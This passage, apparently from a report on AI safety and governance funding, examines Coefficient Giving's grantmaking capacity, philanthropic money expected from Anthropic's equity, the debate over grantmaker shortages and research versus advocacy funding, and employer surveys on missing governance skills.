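Concentration also leaves many funding decisions to the judgement of a few people. Coefficient Giving has sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This greatly helps organisations that need cash quickly, but a grantee with no other large donor has few other funders to approach if it fails to convince those two people.

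Coefficient Giving is trying to become less dependent on Good Ventures. Other donors provided about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025, across all causes. Their grants generally don't appear in its public database, which Berger warned was giving an increasingly inaccurate picture of its work. Adding up the published grants therefore misses a growing part of the money. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which publishes journalism about the field.

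### The money expected from Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. In March, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge nearly tripled in value without the founders promising more, and it would shrink if the share price fell.

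Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches their gifts with its own shares. About half of employees take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company disclosed a big non-cash expense for the match before the listing.

Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) reports that the board may contribute another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline. With the founders' and employees' pledges, about 20% of the company's shares would go to public purposes, or some $300 billion at the listing valuation. Subtracting the founders' share and the fund leaves roughly $110 billion for employees' pledges and the match.

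Very little of this is ready to spend:

| Source | Value at the offer price | What stands between it and a grantee |
|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | The founders must transfer or sell shares and choose causes |
| Employees' pledges and company match | Roughly $110 billion | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $75 billion | Anthropic controls the fund and had published no timetable or eligibility rules by October |

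A pledge is generally a statement of intent, so the donor can delay, pick another cause or give less until the shares change hands. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic will wholly own, and in October the plan still needed stockholders' approval, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The board can decide whether to add more later.

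Shares that an employee has put into a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity, are more secure because the donor can't take them back. But the donor can wait years before recommending where the money should go. Some cash is available already, because in February Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. A nonprofit holds the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna acquired as early investors.

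Donations of legitimately earned shares should be safe from clawbacks like those that followed FTX's collapse. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a team at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that this would hold even if the whole AI industry crashed. But a crash could wipe out gifts that donors had promised but not yet made. An institute that hires now, counting on those gifts, would be taking much the same risk as the people who left their jobs in 2022.

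Anthropic has not announced any money specifically for AI governance. The closest is an earlier commitment of $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on work. The company says the new fund could support nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, and that none of its equity will go to lobbying or political donations, which would rule out some advocacy. Charities for global poverty and animal welfare are also seeking donations from the same employees. Smith quotes Berger as having "basically no idea" how much Coefficient Giving will receive, because the donors are separate individuals.

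Some governance groups may have to refuse the money. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to conduct those reviews. An institute that audited Anthropic while relying on donations from the company's employees would have trouble convincing anyone that it was independent.

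*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models how much money might eventually reach AI safety. It starts with about $310 billion of potential philanthropic wealth from Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, then allows for when owners can sell, how fast they give and which causes they choose. In the central scenario, AI safety gets $6.8 billion a year from 2028, around 2% of the starting sum, but can use only $0.9 billion of it well in the first year. Chuzeville calls this a scenario and not a forecast, and the near-term figures already look too low. Modelled funding for 2027 is $0.41 billion, less than half of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. The model is more useful for showing that a huge fortune can produce a much smaller flow of grants.

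### From totals to salaries

By the end of 2026 there is far more money for AI safety than there was two years earlier, and probably more for governance, though how much more is unknown. These totals don't show whether a particular institute can pay another researcher.

Some of the new money pays for computing power, which governance groups hardly use. Coefficient Giving has encouraged grantees to ask for more computing power as well as higher salaries, and a technical laboratory can spend millions on it without adding any policy posts. Other grants, like much of think tanks' income, are restricted to particular projects. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* describes a grant of $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and briefings led by one named researcher. That is $318,000 a year, enough for about two people at $150,000 each if none of it went on events.

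Well-regarded organisations can run short of money too. Scott Alexander, a writer who has assessed grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied to Muehlhauser's post by naming five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million. Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them, most within the past year. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might need more funding. It might be seeking other donors to stay independent, or its next project might be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's threshold. It might have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or be waiting for a grantmaker to have time to review its request.

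## Why available money goes unspent or misses some kinds of work

Before a donor's money reaches an institute, somebody has to find the project, check it and argue for it. Few people at funders do this work, and their time may now be scarcer than the money.

### How a grant gets made

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes five stages. A staff member, the investigator, finds a person or organisation that might deserve money, has a first conversation, and sends a short write-up to senior colleagues. If those colleagues are interested, the investigator usually spends one to three months finding out what the applicant plans to do, what could go wrong, and how it would use a larger or smaller sum. Complex multi-year grants take four to six months. The investigator then puts the case to senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks.

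Coefficient Giving generally recommends a grant to a partner such as Good Ventures, which does legal checks and then pays. More than 99.5% of the projects that leadership approves get their money, though in 2024 the legal checks and payment took a median of 22 days for an American nonprofit and 76 for a university abroad. Afterwards, the investigator typically checks on progress every six months and starts a new investigation if the grant is due for renewal.

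Coefficient Giving has since shortened its investigations, but it still describes staff time as the main limit on its work. Much of that time goes on judgements that are hard to hurry. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from August 2026, grantmakers in this field rely less on calculation than those in some other causes, and more on rules of thumb, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They also assess people, for instance by talking to an applicant's former co-workers. In policy work they consider whether politicians would take a founder seriously, and the guide recounts grantmakers often doubting that someone would come across well on Capitol Hill.

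Grantmakers start projects as well as evaluate them. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, run one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

Creating a whole organisation takes much longer. The grantmaker has to work out what the field lacks, describe a project that would supply it, find someone to lead the project, and help that person begin. Coefficient Giving has tried to hire recruiters to search for founders. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it expected the difficulty would be getting enough qualified applicants for those jobs.

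In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that his team was doing more "active" grantmaking because nobody had sent good applications for many of the projects he thought necessary, such as a credible scorecard of AI companies and more outside auditors. To free up staff, Coefficient Giving closed its open request for AI governance proposals, so governance groups lost an obvious way to apply in a year when the funder's AI giving was set to nearly triple.

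### The case for more grantmakers

Muehlhauser expected one more AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that the organization routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer hires than it planned, so when a strong candidate turns down an offer, it often hires nobody instead, and the money that person would have directed goes unspent for another year.

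Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient Giving, recalls in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he was the only candidate still under consideration when he got his offer. In the next hiring round, the team wanted three or four people and wasn't sure it would find them.

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on this estimate and had little confidence in it. Including managers and advisers raised it to 70 to 90. If funders give away $1.8 billion in 2026, as seems likely, each of the 30 to 60 grantmakers would handle $30 million to $60 million. The same number of people would have handled $9 million to $18 million each in 2025.

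Hazell also reported that at Coefficient Giving he regularly saw proposals get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them properly, even though they might well have deserved funding. This is more direct evidence than the ratio, though he didn't say how many there were.

A recruit directs more money than they add to total grantmaking, because colleagues would eventually have made some of the same grants. The amount directed also varies a lot. When announcing its spring 2026 hiring round, Coefficient Giving put the average at over $10 million a year per grantmaker, across teams that include biosecurity, and 80,000 Hours warns that a junior grantmaker elsewhere probably won't move $30 million. Muehlhauser was advertising jobs, and 80,000 Hours, which heard similar worries from several funders, gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. They may still be right,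 but these interests are a reason to look closely at the objections.

### Could funders simply hire more, or check less?

Coefficient Giving had at least ten openings in its spring round and extended the deadline by a week because too few people had applied. In June, a rejected applicant replied to Muehlhauser's post, quoting an email that said over 1,500 people had applied, and concluded that the bottleneck was imaginary.

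Perhaps few of the 1,500 were suitable. According to the email, the stronger candidates had already worked on or studied AI safety or a related field, proposed sensible projects, and reasoned well about uncertain benefits. But an employer with 150 applications per post has some choice about how high to set its standard. When a reader asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't make an offer to the runner-up, Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but won't hire anyone below its standard, partly because managers' time is scarce too.

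Scott Alexander, who had named five organisations that could each use another $10 million, complained that appeals like this mislead applicants. Hazell had told him that the people in short supply were relatively senior, with perhaps six or more years' experience. Alexander thought that, if that was true, the advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of able people apply in vain. Muehlhauser partly disagreed. Four members of his own team had joined during or soon after their studies and directed a lot of money within 18 months, though another reader pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But Muehlhauser could take on only a limited number of beginners without more experienced people to manage them.

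Part of the problem is therefore the shortage of supervisors described earlier. One reader concluded that Coefficient Giving should hire more managers. Hazell had already acknowledged that the organization had probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

Alexander's other argument, which is harder to answer, draws on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to assess applicants and direct millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of funds. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund ought to stop if it works so badly that it does harm.

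Muehlhauser answered that the two funders mostly do different jobs. As far as he knew, nearly all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants go to organisations that apply, while most of the new staff time at Coefficient Giving would go into strategy and starting projects. He added that private information made him doubt some of the fund's choices, and he wondered whether grantmakers with more time would have made them. This is a reasonable defence of careful vetting, but it also implies that funders can support existing groups without many more staff. Lightcone Commons, a new funder, is trying to do this with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's selection method, which it aims to make less time-consuming so that it can run four rounds a year. *AI safety funder bulletin* gives 23 August as the first deadline and 23 October as the date for recommendations.

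A reader, Buhl, asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, funders already required less rigour than a year before. Faster decisions carry risks, however. A weak research grant mostly wastes money, but a clumsy campaign may set politicians against a good idea.

Aaron Scher argued in July that the value of extra grantmakers depends heavily on whether active grantmaking works. When money is plentiful, a few grantmakers with a fairly low bar can spend it if there are also plenty of strong applicants. If there are few, hiring more people to read proposals achieves little, and grantmakers must create good projects instead. Scher thought this second situation was closer to the truth, and had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in active grantmaking. Muehlhauser reports strong success with it but gives no figures.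 An older remark by Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, supports Scher's description. He agreed that too few staff had held back technical grants, but had also been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

### How many people are there to fund?

Marcus Abramovitch did a calculation to test whether grantmakers are in short supply. He assumed about 1,400 full-time-equivalent people working on AI safety and about 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. If a typical organisation has around ten staff (a figure he got by asking Claude), each grantmaker would look after about three organisations. Many of these need only a renewal, and many of the 1,400 people work for companies or governments and need no grant. He thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than three organisations.

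A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, writing in a personal capacity, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and the ratio not very informative. The grantmaker thought a better comparison would be with everyone who could work in the field if funded, since much of the job is to bring such people in. Renewals can also take time, because grantmakers use them to discuss strategy or help with key hires. Abramovitch answered that the ratio must mean something, because at one grantmaker per worker everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. He suggested that if the field has more money than good projects, perhaps grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

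The 1,400 figure is extrapolated to May 2026 from Stephen McAleese's counts of the field. He estimated 400 full-time equivalents in 2022, 100 of them in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His updated count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), gives about 1,100, including 500 non-technical staff at 49 organisations. The field grew about 40% a year between the two counts, and another eight months at that rate gives just under 1,400.

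Some of this growth probably comes from more thorough counting. In the updated analysis, the number of non-technical staff grows by about 30% a year. Working back from 500 at that rate gives nearly 230 people in 2022, more than twice the original estimate. If the growth rate for the whole field were 25%, the total for May 2026 would be nearer 1,300.

McAleese listed organisations with the help of web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the staff of each from its website. This method misses people who work on AI safety in ordinary university departments or at companies that don't describe their work that way. It also counts people who work on other things. The first version of the 2025 count gave 25 FTE to a Cambridge research centre, where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. A researcher at Berkeley said his group had about 18 technical staff,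 not the 10 counted.

For questions about grants, the mix of employers matters more than these errors. In that first version, 105 of the 489 non-technical staff worked at the British AI Security Institute, its American counterpart, the European AI Office, OpenAI or DeepMind, none of which depends on philanthropy to pay its governance team. Removing staff like these would strengthen Abramovitch's objection, but adding the missing academics would weaken it.

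The number of grantmakers is even less certain. With 1,400 workers, Hazell's range of 30 to 60 grantmakers gives 23 to 47 people per grantmaker. No ratio can measure how many good proposals are waiting. A funder could settle much of this argument by publishing how many applications it turned down or delayed for lack of staff, and what later happened to them.

### Research and advocacy

Even a well-staffed funder may neglect some kinds of work. The most detailed complaint about this comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. CAIP began with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and was already short of funds when it announced its launch. In 2025 Green-Lowe wrote that its traditional donors had refused to pay for more work and that it would close within 30 days unless others funded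 it, and it did close. His appeal was the first in a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum arguing that funders pay for far too much research and too little advocacy.

For one of these posts, he counted people working on AI governance in the United States, using their organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications and similar jobs as advocates. He split the time of managers and support staff between the two. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalents in research and 55.75 in advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

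The method depends on job titles, and a policy analyst at a think tank may spend many afternoons briefing congressional staff. Green-Lowe allowed for this by supposing that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it. He also left out his own staff of ten, who were about to lose their jobs, and the 22 people at Epoch AI. These choices change the ratio, but not by much:

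| Assumption | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 3.6 |
| Adding CAIP's ten staff, all as advocates | 3.1 |
| Adding Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 4.0 |
| Allowing for researchers' own advocacy | 2.8 |

Green-Lowe offered his list of names only to people with a good reason to see it, so readers can't easily check how he classified anyone. McAleese's count offers a rough comparison. Its first version labelled organisations with 79 staff in total as advocacy groups. The other non-technical groups, excluding governments, AI companies and Open Philanthropy, had 290 people, or 3.7 for each person in an advocacy group. That count covers the whole world and labels entire organisations, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes a large error in Green-Lowe's total less likely.

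Whether a three-to-one ratio is too high depends on how research changes policy. Green-Lowe compares the field to a building site. One surveyor can make a hundred carpenters more productive, but with a single carpenter, a fifth surveyor adds almost nothing. In his view, advocates are the carpenters because they persuade the legislators who can change what AI companies do. A theoretical paper helps only if someone turns it into a proposal, someone else drafts a bill, and an advocate then gets a politician to read it. He had met congressional staff who didn't know that existing whistleblower laws failed to cover employees of AI companies, and explaining this took a conversation and no new research.

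The analogy leaves out that a good paper, unlike a surveyor's plan for one site, can be used by many advocates and officials in any country, and that some researchers advise governments directly. Also, a carpenter knows what a house should look like, but governance experts still disagree about which laws would help, so an extra advocate may push hard for the wrong one. Uncertainty about whether work would help or harm, which made Muehlhauser cautious in 2020, is therefore a stronger reason for caution about advocacy than about research.

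For the same reason, research and training had received most of Open Philanthropy's AI funding by late 2024, according to Muehlhauser. Green-Lowe suspects that habit also plays a part. He looked at the backgrounds of staff at five funders and found almost four academic researchers for each expert in political advocacy. People who have written papers may more easily see the merit in proposals to write papers.

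### What funders told CAIP

In rejection letters that Green-Lowe published, Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its political skills and thought its lobbying record wasn't strong enough. It also said it sets an "especially high bar" for advocacy groups organised under section 501(c)(4) of the American tax code. These groups may lobby without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations and donor-advised funds avoid them. Open Philanthropy wrote that several such groups were doing great work but that there weren't enough donors to fund them all.

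Longview likewise told CAIP that it knew of more promising policy projects than its donors could pay for. Both letters describe a lack of money at a time when total funding for AI safety was growing quickly. The total is misleading because money for research fellows often can't be spent on lobbyists.

Tristan Williams, a former CAIP employee, acknowledged that the organization had hired too fast, put people in jobs that didn't suit them, and lost two founding members early. After talking to people who knew the funders, he came to think these mistakes mattered more than he had supposed, but he still believed that funders set the bar for advocacy too high. He said CAIP had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, and three offices had accepted its edits to draft bills. The value of this work is hard to judge because a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to the quality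 of the edits.

Other advocates had more success raising money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes Williams's assessment that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large Open Philanthropy grants for both its charitable and its lobbying arms, and so was less short of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also backed CAIP more than once. These cases show that funders don't refuse to support advocacy in general, but they are consistent with funders holding it to a higher standard and having less money that is suitable for it.

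Green-Lowe's complaint about procedure is stronger than his complaint about bias. He had helped run government grant rounds for homelessness services, in which applicants knew in advance how many points they could earn for each result. None of CAIP's funders gave it a score or a target. The Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, did average its managers' ratings on a scale from -5 to +5, and at one point required an average of at least 2.9, but each manager decided what deserved a high rating. One grantmaker objected that groups would abuse fixed targets, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with Congress if funders counted meetings. That danger is real, but a funder could still publish its criteria and explain how an applicant fell short.

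Some governance work falls outside a funder's remit. Coefficient Giving's request for governance proposals excluded work without major relevance to global catastrophic risks. Even an excellent group studying discrimination by hiring software would have had no chance of funding through that request, however many grantmakers were available to read its proposal.

### A shortage beside a surplus

Limited staff time also affects which eligible groups get money. Suppose a funder has $120 million and enough staff for 20 investigations a year, each taking about the same time regardless of grant size. Large institutes can each use $5 million. A new policy group needs only $300,000 and would do twice as much good per dollar, so funding it does as much good as giving an institute $600,000. An hour spent investigating an institute therefore achieves more than eight times as much as an hour spent investigating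 the group. The funder sensibly investigates 20 institutes, gives them $100 million, and ends the year with $20 million unspent. It would gladly fund the policy group too, but has no staff time left to investigate it.

In practice, investigations vary in length, and Coefficient Giving lets some senior staff make small grants without the usual approval. But legal and administrative costs depend more on the number of grants than on their size, as one reader of Muehlhauser's post observed, so small groups remain at a disadvantage. If someone gave the funder in the example another $10 million, it would have $30 million left over at the end of the year. A donor who gave the policy group $300,000 directly would solve its problem, but would first have to do the vetting that the funder had no time to do.

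## What people who hire say they lack

Coefficient Giving has trouble finding grantmakers, and the research institutes and think tanks it funds also report that they can't find the people they want. Several studies have asked employers which skills are missing, but the studies are small, and most cover technical research better than governance.

### Policy development

In 2023 a researcher who had worked with GovAI on bringing people into the field interviewed employers at research organisations, think tanks and AI companies. The researcher prepared topics but could also follow up on whatever the employers raised. There were only a few interviews, totalling about five hours. Every employer wanted people for policy development, the work of turning a broad aim into a concrete proposal for what a government or AI company should do. Demand was high because opportunities to get such proposals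 adopted had started to arise more often.

Few people could do this work because it requires two abilities that rarely go together. Suppose someone proposes that the United States stop big technology companies from buying AI start-ups. A researcher has to ask whether this would slow AI progress, whether slower progress would make AI safer, and whether American companies would lose ground to Chinese ones. Each question leads to others. For example, the effect on progress depends partly on whether researchers have more new ideas when they are spread across many start-ups than when they work in a few large firms. Nobody can pursue all of these questions, so the researcher needs the judgement to pick the few that matter.

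The proposal also needs someone who knows the institutions and can find out which agency could block a purchase, how its official procedure differs from what its staff do, and whether its current leaders would be interested. A philosophy graduate may be good at the first part of the job and a former civil servant at the second. If one applicant in ten has each ability, and the two are unrelated, only one in a hundred has both.

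Knowledge of one country's institutions is also hard to apply in another. One reader of the findings pointed out that someone highly qualified to develop policy in Britain could be badly underqualified to do it in the United States or India. The field might therefore have enough policy developers in total but too few in Brussels.

Beyond this shared need, employers wanted different things. GovAI looked for researchers who could run their own programme of work with little supervision, and for people who could explain important ideas clearly in writing. Rethink Priorities, another research organisation, could not grow as it wanted until it hired a research manager. Think tanks needed people who could quickly write a memo for a decision-maker when an opportunity arose, and who were comfortable learning about subjects such as chip manufacturing. AI companies wanted policy developers too, along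 with people who could win colleagues' agreement so that the proposals went ahead.

Two people who knew the technical side also described a lack of people who can make vague questions precise. An outside engineer can answer a precise question about hardware, but many important questions are vague. One example was how good decentralised training (training a model on computers in many different places) will get. Someone first has to work out what would count as an answer, which takes both technical knowledge and a sense of why the question matters for policy.

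Employers also described where junior researchers tended to fall short. Some put a lot of effort into learning who was working on what in AI governance, which is easy to pick up on the job, but knew too little about how governments make policy, how companies train advanced models, or how existing law deals with competition and product safety. Some had trouble breaking a complex question into parts. Poor writing also held some back, though employers thought writing was easier to improve than reasoning.

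The results may reflect GovAI's idea of good work, because GovAI was one of the employers and its Ben Garfinkel advised on the project. The interviews didn't cover advocacy groups. The researcher also warned that an employer interested in some kind of person was not necessarily about to advertise a job for one.

### Experienced people who need little supervision

More than two years later, in the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering AI safety, held a larger set of interviews. It spoke to 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and the remarks on governance come from fewer of them.

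Employers in the earlier interviews likewise said that governance candidates most often lacked knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. Reading helps only up to a point, because much of the skill is judging when to push a proposal and how to work with people from both parties. Employers thought that successful candidates could build relationships with opponents, settle for part of what they wanted, and keep going when progress was slow, which some strong analysts couldn't do.

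Technical organisations mainly lacked senior people who could supervise others, so employers waited for recruits who could work independently from the start. Because a hiring mistake is so damaging, they also relied heavily on trusted colleagues' opinions of candidates they had worked with. They gave little weight to university references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant. Some employers wanted four-week work trials, which would let them test four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship does, though the trials would produce less research. Others thought that even three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

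A few larger organisations had the capacity to take on more staff, but internal rules on headcount stopped them. More applicants wouldn't have helped these employers, and more money might not have either.

AI tools were making employers value experience even more. Senior engineers got much more out of coding agents than junior engineers, because they noticed when the AI made a bad design choice and could tell it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for routine technical work and more people with good judgement or skill in dealing with others. AI agents have improved so much since then that the change could come sooner.

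Something similar could happen in governance. Junior analysts often start by summarising research and drafting memos, which AI can also do, and a beginner may not notice when a model misdescribes an agency's powers. But the MATS evidence comes from engineering, and nobody seems to have asked governance employers the same question. If they do stop hiring beginners, they will make their shortage of experienced staff worse in a few years.

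It is also unclear how well employers predict their needs. When a reader asked MATS whether its previous study of hiring needs, from 2024, had been right, MATS replied that nobody had formally checked but that the predictions seemed roughly correct.

Experienced people who can run organisations are also in short supply. In late April 2026 a fieldbuilder, someone whose job is to bring new people into the field, gathered every public document they could find on AI safety hiring from about the past three years. The fieldbuilder had also interviewed five senior operations professionals, whose accounts, together with some unpublished data, suggested that heads of operations and chiefs of staff were especially scarce. Without a head of operations, an institute may be unable to hire several researchers, because nobody has time to recruit them or manage the growing team.

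Employers can usually find an accountant or a lawyer outside the field. For senior operations posts, they tend to want someone both experienced and committed to AI safety, but most candidates they meet are either committed beginners or experienced people with little interest in the subject. An institute willing to hire skilled managers from ordinary businesses and teach them about AI would have many more candidates, though it would have to trust their judgement about what mattered.

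Employers hiring for policy work seemed to want two kinds of people, according to the fieldbuilder's unpublished data. They wanted candidates with both technical and policy knowledge, such as someone who understood how to test a model and could turn that knowledge into a workable standard. They also wanted experienced political operators who knew how to get a measure through a legislature or a ministry. A job may also require living in Washington or Brussels, holding a particular citizenship, or passing a security check, which excludes some able candidates.

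The same search found "close to zero" public information on what governance organisations need. The most comprehensive public account was still the handful of interviews from 2023. On many other subjects the review relied heavily on MATS and on Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, so its agreement with them adds little independent support. The fieldbuilder had been in AI safety for only four months, was less sure about policy and governance than about any other part of the field, and asked employers to publish more.

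### A claim from the 2026 summit

In February 2026 the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed people coming to its Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on dangers to humanity's survival. The organisers published the answers of the 59 attendees who agreed to share them, along with a summary of what attendees believed. The summary includes the line "Talent, not funding, is currently the binding constraint on the AI safety field."

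The organisers took that result from memos that attendees had written for one another, not from a survey question, and they didn't publish how many memos made the claim. The survey asked which kinds of work should get more "resources", which covers both money and people, so we can't tell from the answers which of the two is scarcer.

Fifty-eight attendees chose up to three of 14 kinds of work that they thought most deserved significantly more resources. The favourites were advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Because the attendees are close to the funders Green-Lowe criticises, their answers lend some support to his complaint that those funders neglect advocacy. But respondents who chose advocacy may have had in mind either a lack of money to pay lobbyists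 or a lack of good lobbyists applying for jobs.

One respondent drew a distinction that the survey's categories missed, between recruiting experienced people who could start and lead organisations and training juniors. The respondent thought recruiting experienced people was much more important, and that most existing fellowships in effect served as internship programmes for AI companies.

A reader who works in the field objected to calling these the views of AI safety's leaders. The organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by some of the most prominent people who held those ideas, and then polled the guests. The reader guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject. One of the organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were most prominent, and that many people had probably filled in the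 survey before reading any. Another critic named five groups with distinct outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. An attendee thought about half of these groups were decently represented.

The objection about reading material mainly concerned a different finding, that the field should pay more attention to people using AI to seize power. But the choice of guests also matters for the claim about talent. People who lead funded organisations notice their own vacancies. Someone whose group had closed for lack of money, as the Center for AI Policy did, would be less likely to attend and more likely to disagree with the claim.

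### Companies that use AI

Companies outside the AI industry also hire for governance, and there are much larger surveys of them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a membership body, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories in spring 2024. According to IAPP's *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), 23.5% said finding qualified AI professionals was difficult. A chart in the same report gives the figure as 31%. The report doesn't explain the gap, but the chart may leave out organisations that weren't working on AI governance. About 77% were working on it, and 31% of 77% is roughly 24%.

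By either figure, fewer than half of respondents named a shortage of people. The most common difficulties, named by 49% each, were that their organisations didn't understand AI and that they didn't understand their legal duties. Budget constraints were named by 32%, almost the same share as the shortage of professionals. The question was also about "AI professionals", so some respondents may have had engineers in mind.

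In answer to a separate question, 64% of respondents said their organisation's AI governance budget was too small for its duties and aims. The share was 77% among those who reported a shortage of qualified people. Some of these employers may have failed to find people because they couldn't pay enough, in which case both complaints result from a lack of money.

Almost all respondents wanted more staff. Only 10 of 671 expected to need no additional people for AI governance over the following year, and the average need was 9.8 people. Yet just 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time. Some of the rest probably planned to give the work to existing employees, often from the privacy or legal team. Recruitment was much more common where there was money for it:

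| Annual budget for AI governance | Say the budget is too small | Recruiting AI governance professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100,000 | 64% | 6% |
| $100,000 to $999,999 | 70% | 13% |
| $1 million to $4.9 million | 55% | 18% |
| Over $5 million | 31% | 38% |

Large companies have bigger budgets but also more AI systems to check, so money may not fully explain this pattern. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if many employers needed people but had no post to offer them. In the terms introduced earlier, much of this is unmet need and relatively little is unmet demand.

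These are the latest detailed IAPP figures on hiring for AI governance, although they are more than two years old. The association's next survey, in spring 2025, covered digital governance more broadly, and *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025) left team sizes and recruitment to later publications. For IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), nearly 600 people each chose the three most important risks to the governance of digital technology from a list of 22. One in five chose a lack of budget and resources for staff, methods and tools, and 24% chose politicians giving governance and compliance a lower priority. A shortage of qualified people was not among the ten most common answers.

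Privacy teams, which often take on AI governance, also seem to have less to work with. ISACA, a professional association for digital trust and security, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals and reported in January 2026 that their resources had become more limited. The median team among respondents had shrunk from eight people to five in a year, and 65% said their jobs were more stressful than five years earlier. A company that cuts its privacy team while giving it AI systems to check may well find that nobody has the right skills, but it has also chosen to employ fewer people.

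Employers don't agree on what makes someone qualified. Small companies often want one person who understands AI, has managed risk and compliance, and can turn legislation into company rules, while large ones divide this work among several people. In September 2026, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* was still setting out the profession's jobs and the skills each requires. Respondents who report a shortage of qualified people may therefore be applying very different standards.

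### Employers and rejected applicants

An employer spends nothing by telling an interviewer that good people are scarce. Employers in 80,000 Hours' 2018 survey also spent nothing when they valued keeping a recent recruit at sums that sometimes reached millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* offered four explanations for these estimates, the first being that they might be wrong. Nobody was offering the money, so an employer had no reason to work out carefully what it would accept in exchange for losing the recruit.

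Interviews about skills avoid these hypothetical sums, but neither the 2023 interviews nor the MATS study reported what the jobs paid, so we can't tell from them how many of the shortages were about pay. Some of the organisations that collect these complaints also stand to gain from them, though the complaints may be justified. MATS trains researchers, and the IAPP sells training and certification. In an earlier IAPP survey, 31% of respondents cited a lack of qualified AI governance professionals, and 33% a lack of professional training and certification.

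The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board said that many well-qualified applicants lacked the specific skills and background knowledge the jobs required, and that employers struggled to manage a larger staff. Rejected applicants often conclude that employers have plenty of people to choose from, and the manager was replying to one who wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that every job seemed to attract hundreds of candidates with excellent credentials, so calls for more people were misleading.

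The applicant wasn't satisfied, and pointed out that technology companies that urgently needed staff during the Covid pandemic had hired people who were not a perfect fit and trained them. If AI is as urgent as these organisations believe, the applicant argued, they should do the same, and spend money on the managers and training required. Willingness to train imperfect candidates is a reasonable test of how badly an employer needs people. But many of those technology companies later laid off thousands of workers, which gives a small nonprofit some reason to be careful.

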